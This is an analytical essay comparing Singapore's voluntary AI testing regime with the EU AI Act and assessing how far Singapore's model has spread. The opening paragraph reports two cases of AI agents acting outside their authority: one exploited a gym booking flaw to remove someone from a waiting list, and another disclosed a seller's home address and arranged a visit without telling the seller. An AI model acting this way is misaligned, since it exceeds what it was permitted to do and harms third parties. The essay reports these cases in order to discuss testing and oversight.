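The guide to testing agents comes closest to the foundation's own work. AsiaOne reported that it draws on the sandbox, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and more than 20 industry participants. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave examples of what it should help companies catch. One agent exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system to remove another person from a waiting list. Another gave a seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a visit without telling the seller. These are small cases of a system acting outside its authority, so the guide brings application testing closer to the question of control. But a company that follows it learns how its own agent behaves in its own setting, usually after the developer has released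 the underlying model.

The agreement with Microsoft deals with models more directly. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) linked it to concern over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them without human help. Malay Mail (2026) listed the areas of cooperation as research, information sharing and a policy framework for trusted access. According to TechNode Global, the partners and the Singapore AI Safety Institute will explore how governments and infrastructure operators could get access to frontier models for uses such as safety testing, and will write a joint white paper.

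This work addresses the gap that Lim describes, but it is also the most concrete example for the capture argument. Microsoft develops AI models and will help draft proposals for how governments get access to such models to test them. Nothing suggests that the proposals will be weak, and Microsoft knows things about secure access that IMDA needs to learn. Still, the white paper would be easier to trust if it had a co-author from outside the industry.

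Anthropic has pledged technical exchanges with the Singapore government to evaluate its models, Koh reported in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (2026). The agreement also covers incident response, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (2026). Anthropic announced it at the opening of its Singapore office, so the government welcomed an investor and arranged to evaluate its products on the same day. The pledge could lead to tests before release, but it does not entitle Singapore to them.

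No Singaporean body in the table can require a developer to hand over a frontier model before release. The mapping paper found that Singapore's institute, like most of its counterparts abroad, has no enforcement powers. The government promised in its 2023 national AI strategy to test frontier models itself, but this does not oblige developers to supply them. The UK's institute tests models that companies submit voluntarily, which shows that voluntary access can work but also lets the companies decide what the institute can examine.

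The division of labour is therefore a fair defence of the foundation, but a weaker one of Singapore's system as a whole. The foundation could also do more to connect the two kinds of testing. Companies in the sandbox already publish which foundation model their application uses. They could add whether anyone independent of the developer has tested that model for severe risks, and where to find the results.

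## Is Singapore's model a sound alternative to the EU AI Act, and has it spread?

The best case for Singapore's voluntary approach starts from its inability to make a foreign developer hand over a frontier model. A strict law on how companies train models would probably change very little, because the developers work elsewhere and could do without a market of about six million people. Lim makes this point, and adds that international firms come to a hub like Singapore partly because they can predict its rules and trust its institutions. Lim also points out that Singapore has few workers and sees AI as a way to raise productivity, so it wants companies to find AI easy to adopt.

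Allen and colleagues add a diplomatic reason for Singapore's voluntary approach. The US, the EU and China each regulate AI differently, and Singapore imports more technology than it exports. A binding law that suited one of the three might conflict with the rules of another. Voluntary guidance avoids that risk, and it may appeal to the region's other small and medium-sized countries.

At Davos in 2025, the Bloomberg journalist Haslinda Amin described Singapore as "pretty relaxed" about regulating AI. Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister, replied that it had "an elaborate code of conduct" and used a "very light touch in terms of regulation" to stay flexible, as Harjani recounted in Issues in Science and Technology. This is a weak answer to the criticism, because companies may ignore the code. Lim answers it better by treating the voluntary tools as one of three layers.

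### The law beneath the tools

The bottom layer is existing law, which Singapore enforces, as two cases unrelated to AI show. Its privacy regulator has published enforcement decisions since 2016 and imposed penalties totalling S$1 million over a data breach at the health group SingHealth. In July 2025 its financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, imposed penalties totalling S$27.45 million on nine institutions.

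On top of that, Singapore has narrow statutes, which Parliament can pass quickly. In late 2024, Parliament took about five weeks to ban deepfakes of candidates in election advertising. A 2025 law lets the police order a bank to restrict a customer's account when they have reason to believe the customer is about to pay a scammer.

AI Verify and the sandbox belong to the top layer, assurance. Lim assumes that if companies can demonstrate that their systems are trustworthy, this can partly substitute for a general AI law. If a bank's chatbot leaks customer data, the bank is accountable to the privacy regulator whether or not it ran Project Moonshot. The foundation's tools help the bank prevent the leak, while the threat of punishment comes from the layer below.

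This position is much stronger than Gan's, but it doesn't account for harms that are hard to see. Lim observes that the system moves fastest on harms that citizens can see, such as scams and deepfakes. A borrower turned down by a biased model usually can't tell that the model is biased, and neither can Parliament, so nobody presses for a five-week statute. Compulsory testing would be most useful for this kind of harm.

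The argument from size is also weaker than it seems. Singapore's authorities used a law on online crime to issue a directive to Meta in September 2025 over impersonation scams, and by early 2026 they had issued three more, to Meta, Apple and Google. A small state can evidently give orders to very large foreign firms about what happens within its borders. Singapore's size is a good reason not to try to govern how those firms train their models, but it doesn't justify excusing a bank in Singapore from testing the model that decides who gets a loan. To justify that, defenders have to rely on the cost of compulsory tests and the immaturity of the methods.

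### What the EU makes compulsory

The EU AI Act imposes heavier duties on riskier systems. The bank's customer-service chatbot would face a light duty, which is that users must know they are dealing with a machine. AI Verify includes this as a voluntary check. A model that scores loan applicants counts as high-risk, as do many systems used in hiring, education and policing.

Singapore lets companies test their own AI systems, and the EU also lets companies assess their own systems in most high-risk categories. The European Commission's *Article 43*, part of its online guide to the Act, gives the rules. In seven of the eight sensitive areas of use listed in an annex to the Act, including credit, the provider (usually the company that developed the system) carries out an assessment called internal control, with no independent body involved. The exception is biometrics, such as face recognition,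 but even there the provider may assess its own system if it has fully applied recognised standards. AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, follows the procedure in those laws, which may require an outside assessor.

Internal control resembles filling in an AI Verify checklist. According to *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the relevant annex, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the AI system complies, and verifies that it developed the system in line with that documentation.

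The two systems differ more in what surrounds the test, as they would for a bank that builds its own loan-scoring model:

| | Singapore | EU, once the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to assess the model | None under a general AI law | The bank must assess it before using it |
| Assessor | The bank, or a tester it hires | The bank |
| Penalty for not assessing it | None under AI Verify | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
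| Redress for a rejected borrower | A claim under existing law, such as data protection | Existing law, plus a right to complain to a regulator and a right to an explanation |

The explanation in the last row is what Jasmin Lau, the Singaporean minister of state, said people in the borrower's position are entitled to.

A self-assessment is worth more when the company has a legal duty to document it, even if the same people carry it out. Suppose the two banks with the 95% and 90% thresholds had been testing loan-scoring models in the EU. Both would have to keep technical documentation that lets the authorities judge whether the model complies. An inspector could ask for the second bank's file and question why it set its minimum after seeing the score. The bank's staff would still have run the test, with all the weaknesses of self-testing, but they would have known that someone who could fine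 the bank might read the file.

The Act also requires providers to reassess a high-risk system after substantially modifying it, whereas AI Verify leaves reassessment to the company. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough qualified assessors. The foundation's accreditation programme is one way to relieve a shortage of assessors in Singapore.

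Legal force also has drawbacks. Verstappen (2025) draws on expert interviews and published literature to compare the two approaches in *AI Governance in Singapore*, a brief commissioned by the Dutch government's innovation network there. Verstappen finds Singapore's approach less enforceable but easier to fit to each sector, because the EU's broad risk categories make it hard to allow for differences between sectors. Verstappen also warns that top-down rules need strong enforcement because organisations may not take them to heart.

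### Two unfinished systems

In December 2026 much of this comparison is still theoretical, because the EU has postponed its high-risk duties, which were due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending law published by the Council of the European Union (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the eight sensitive areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. That was six days before the original deadline, so Singapore's defenders can fairly point out that binding law isn't always predictable.

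The reasons for the delay also support Singapore's case. According to the amending law, the delay was due to the late arrival of technical standards and guidance and the slow creation of national enforcement authorities. IMDA gives the lack of agreed standards as its reason for waiting, and the EU ran into the same problem after passing its law. However, the EU now has a date by which the duty applies, while Singapore has none.

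The EU is clearly ahead in regulating the models themselves. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. The small-state argument is strong here. The EU can make such demands because few developers would give up its market, but Singapore could not count on developers staying in its own.

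The EU and Singapore could use the delay to learn from each other. By 2 August 2027, every EU member state must have a working regulatory sandbox in which companies can develop and test AI under a plan agreed with the authorities. Sandbox organisers could start from what IMDA and the foundation learned about writing test questions and checking automated graders. Singapore could decide which of its voluntary checks are mature enough to require, beginning with uses such as lending that already have a regulator. The Monetary Authority of Singapore has made a start by consulting on guidelines for managing AI risk in financial institutions.

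Kashyap (2026) suggests in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* that in any such transition, governments should settle what records a bank or hospital keeps, what its AI supplier must disclose, and who responds when a model changes or fails. Singapore could ask for all of this without an AI Act, and a bank would need much of it under either system.

### Counting what the rules cover

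In *Navigating Governance Paradigms* (2024), Luna, Tan and colleagues at Singapore Management University tried to compare six governments' approaches to generative AI numerically. They collected 15 official documents from the EU, the US, China, Canada, the UK and Singapore. From these they listed 15 governance processes, such as testing a model or labelling its output, and checked which ones each government's documents covered. For Singapore they used the framework that IMDA and the foundation wrote together, so the result applies to the foundation's work as well as national policy.

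The EU covered 92% of the processes, the US 75%, Canada 31% and the UK about 22%. Singapore covered five processes fully and five partly, and missed five. It did best on testing, where it covered all four parts: testing in context, testing with hostile inputs, benchmarking, and guarding against attacks. The EU covered two of the four. Singapore was also the only one of the six to cover toxic output fully. Its gaps included users' rights and control, which only the EU covered, and control over who can access generated content.

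Allen, Luna and colleagues call these results promising for Singapore but in need of refinement. The pattern fits the rest of the evidence. Singapore has thought hard about how to test AI, but much less about what people can do when AI harms them.

The percentages deserve less weight. The method gives a voluntary guideline the same credit as a law with fines, which favours Singapore. The US score drew on a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Some of the coding is also debatable. The researchers marked incident reporting as missing in Singapore, but Allen and colleagues list it among the nine dimensions of the Singaporean framework. Most importantly, the study did not look at results, and a document can mention a process that no company carries out.

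### What has spread

Singapore's clearest influence is on other governments' guidance. In early 2024 the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a guide to AI governance and ethics. Allen and colleagues find it broadly consistent with the voluntary framework that Singapore first issued in 2019, since its principles are similar and it also lets companies adapt the advice. Hagemann, in *From Soft Law to Soft Power*, credits Singapore's leadership for the guide. Hagemann works on AI policy at IBM, one of the foundation's premier members, but wrote in a personal capacity. The guide is good evidence that Singapore's ideas have spread, but weaker evidence for the foundation, because the guide is voluntary and its ideas come from a framework that predates both AI Verify and the foundation.

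In 2024 Singapore also worked with Rwanda to publish an AI playbook for small states, which offers governments non-binding advice and examples.

Work on shared tests and standards could have more lasting effects. Anyone abroad who uses the safety benchmarks from IMDA's work with Google and MLCommons is using tests that Singapore helped design. Singaporean experts also sit on working groups of the international committee that writes AI standards, where Singapore has proposed the standard on benchmarking and red teaming. European standards bodies can adopt international standards, so this may be the most likely way for Singaporean methods to become part of EU compliance. The standard has to be finished first, and other countries will help decide its content.

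Use of AI Verify abroad is the hardest kind of influence to show. Foreign firms have joined the foundation's programmes, but neither Hagemann nor Lim names a foreign regulator that requires AI Verify or accepts AI Verify reports in place of its own checks.

### One audit for several regulators

Singapore has also produced crosswalks, which match the items in its framework to those in another. IMDA completed one with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in late 2023, and another covers the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. A bank that has documented its bias tests for AI Verify can save some work by using a crosswalk to find where the same documents fit in the other framework.

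Chris Chen, an angel investor who runs a start-up accelerator in Singapore, claims far more for them. In Asia Times in May 2026, he promised companies that use AI Verify "simultaneous credibility with Singaporean, American, and European regulators in a single audit pass".

AI Verify has no pass mark, so companies have no passing result to present abroad. NIST writes voluntary guidance and does not regulate AI companies, so matching its framework does not bring a regulator's approval. Hagemann, who is enthusiastic about the NIST crosswalk, acknowledges that it is not binding. When EU law requires an outside assessor, only a body designated under the AI Act can carry out the assessment, as the amending law restates, and the foundation's accreditation doesn't give a testing firm that status. If the bank assesses its own loan-scoring model, it could include its AI Verify results in the file,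 but it would still have to show that the model meets the Act's requirements.

As further evidence, Chen says that India followed Singapore in adopting ISO/IEC 42001. That is an international standard, so India's choice is weak evidence of demand for Singapore's own tools.

His comparison with Underwriters Laboratories is more interesting. The American company began testing electrical products in 1894, and its mark became nearly essential for selling them in the US. If large buyers required tests by the foundation's accredited firms, Singapore could gain similar influence without a treaty. But Underwriters Laboratories certifies products, and the foundation has so far declined to certify AI systems.

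Lim, who supports the Singaporean model, says its success depends partly on recognition abroad: "Assurance is worth little if no one else honours it". He reports that Singapore is working with the US towards mutual recognition. In August 2026 he said that ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement, if its final text extended to AI testing, would be an early sign of whether the region would follow.

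ASEAN's members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement in Manila on 14 November 2026. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) reports that it is legally binding, takes effect 180 days after signing and includes common rules on AI. *ASEAN Set To Sign Digital Economy Agreement In November* (Abu Hassan, 2026) reports that Singapore's trade ministry had also presented AI in May as one of the new areas the agreement addresses. Neither article mentions AI testing or the recognition of test reports. Gan named digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents as the early projects.

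The agreement could still help because it lets countries that are ready start a project and others join later. Singapore could therefore propose mutual recognition of AI tests to one or two willing neighbours, and it will have a good opportunity to do so when it chairs ASEAN in 2027. Its announced plans for that year focus on shared AI tools, wider adoption by small firms and easier cross-border data flows (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*).

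### Whether others can copy it

Vietnam's AI law, the first comprehensive one in Southeast Asia, took effect on 1 March 2026. Like the EU's, it puts stricter requirements on riskier systems. Kashyap reports that two days before it took effect, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked for an 18-month moratorium. Vietnam went ahead, but gave systems already in use 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. South Korea also has a general AI law. The two countries' choices weaken the idea that Asia is settling on Singapore's model, though they don't prove that the EU's is better.

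Any government that wants to follow Singapore can recommend AI Verify, because the software is free. But the tool depends on institutions that other countries can't copy, including a privacy regulator with ten years of enforcement decisions and a parliament that passes a targeted law in five weeks. Singapore's speed owes something to its small size and the long dominance of one party, and few countries have both.

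Allen and colleagues therefore doubt that every aspect of the approach would work elsewhere in ASEAN, where economies, institutions and resources differ greatly. ERIA's *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future*, a policy brief from a regional research institute, counts only six ASEAN members with an explicit AI strategy. Lim doesn't present the model as a universal template either. He draws three principles from it, the first of which is to put enforceable digital laws in place. A government that adopted the testing tools without such laws would have only the voluntary part of Singapore's system, and little recourse when a company ignored it.
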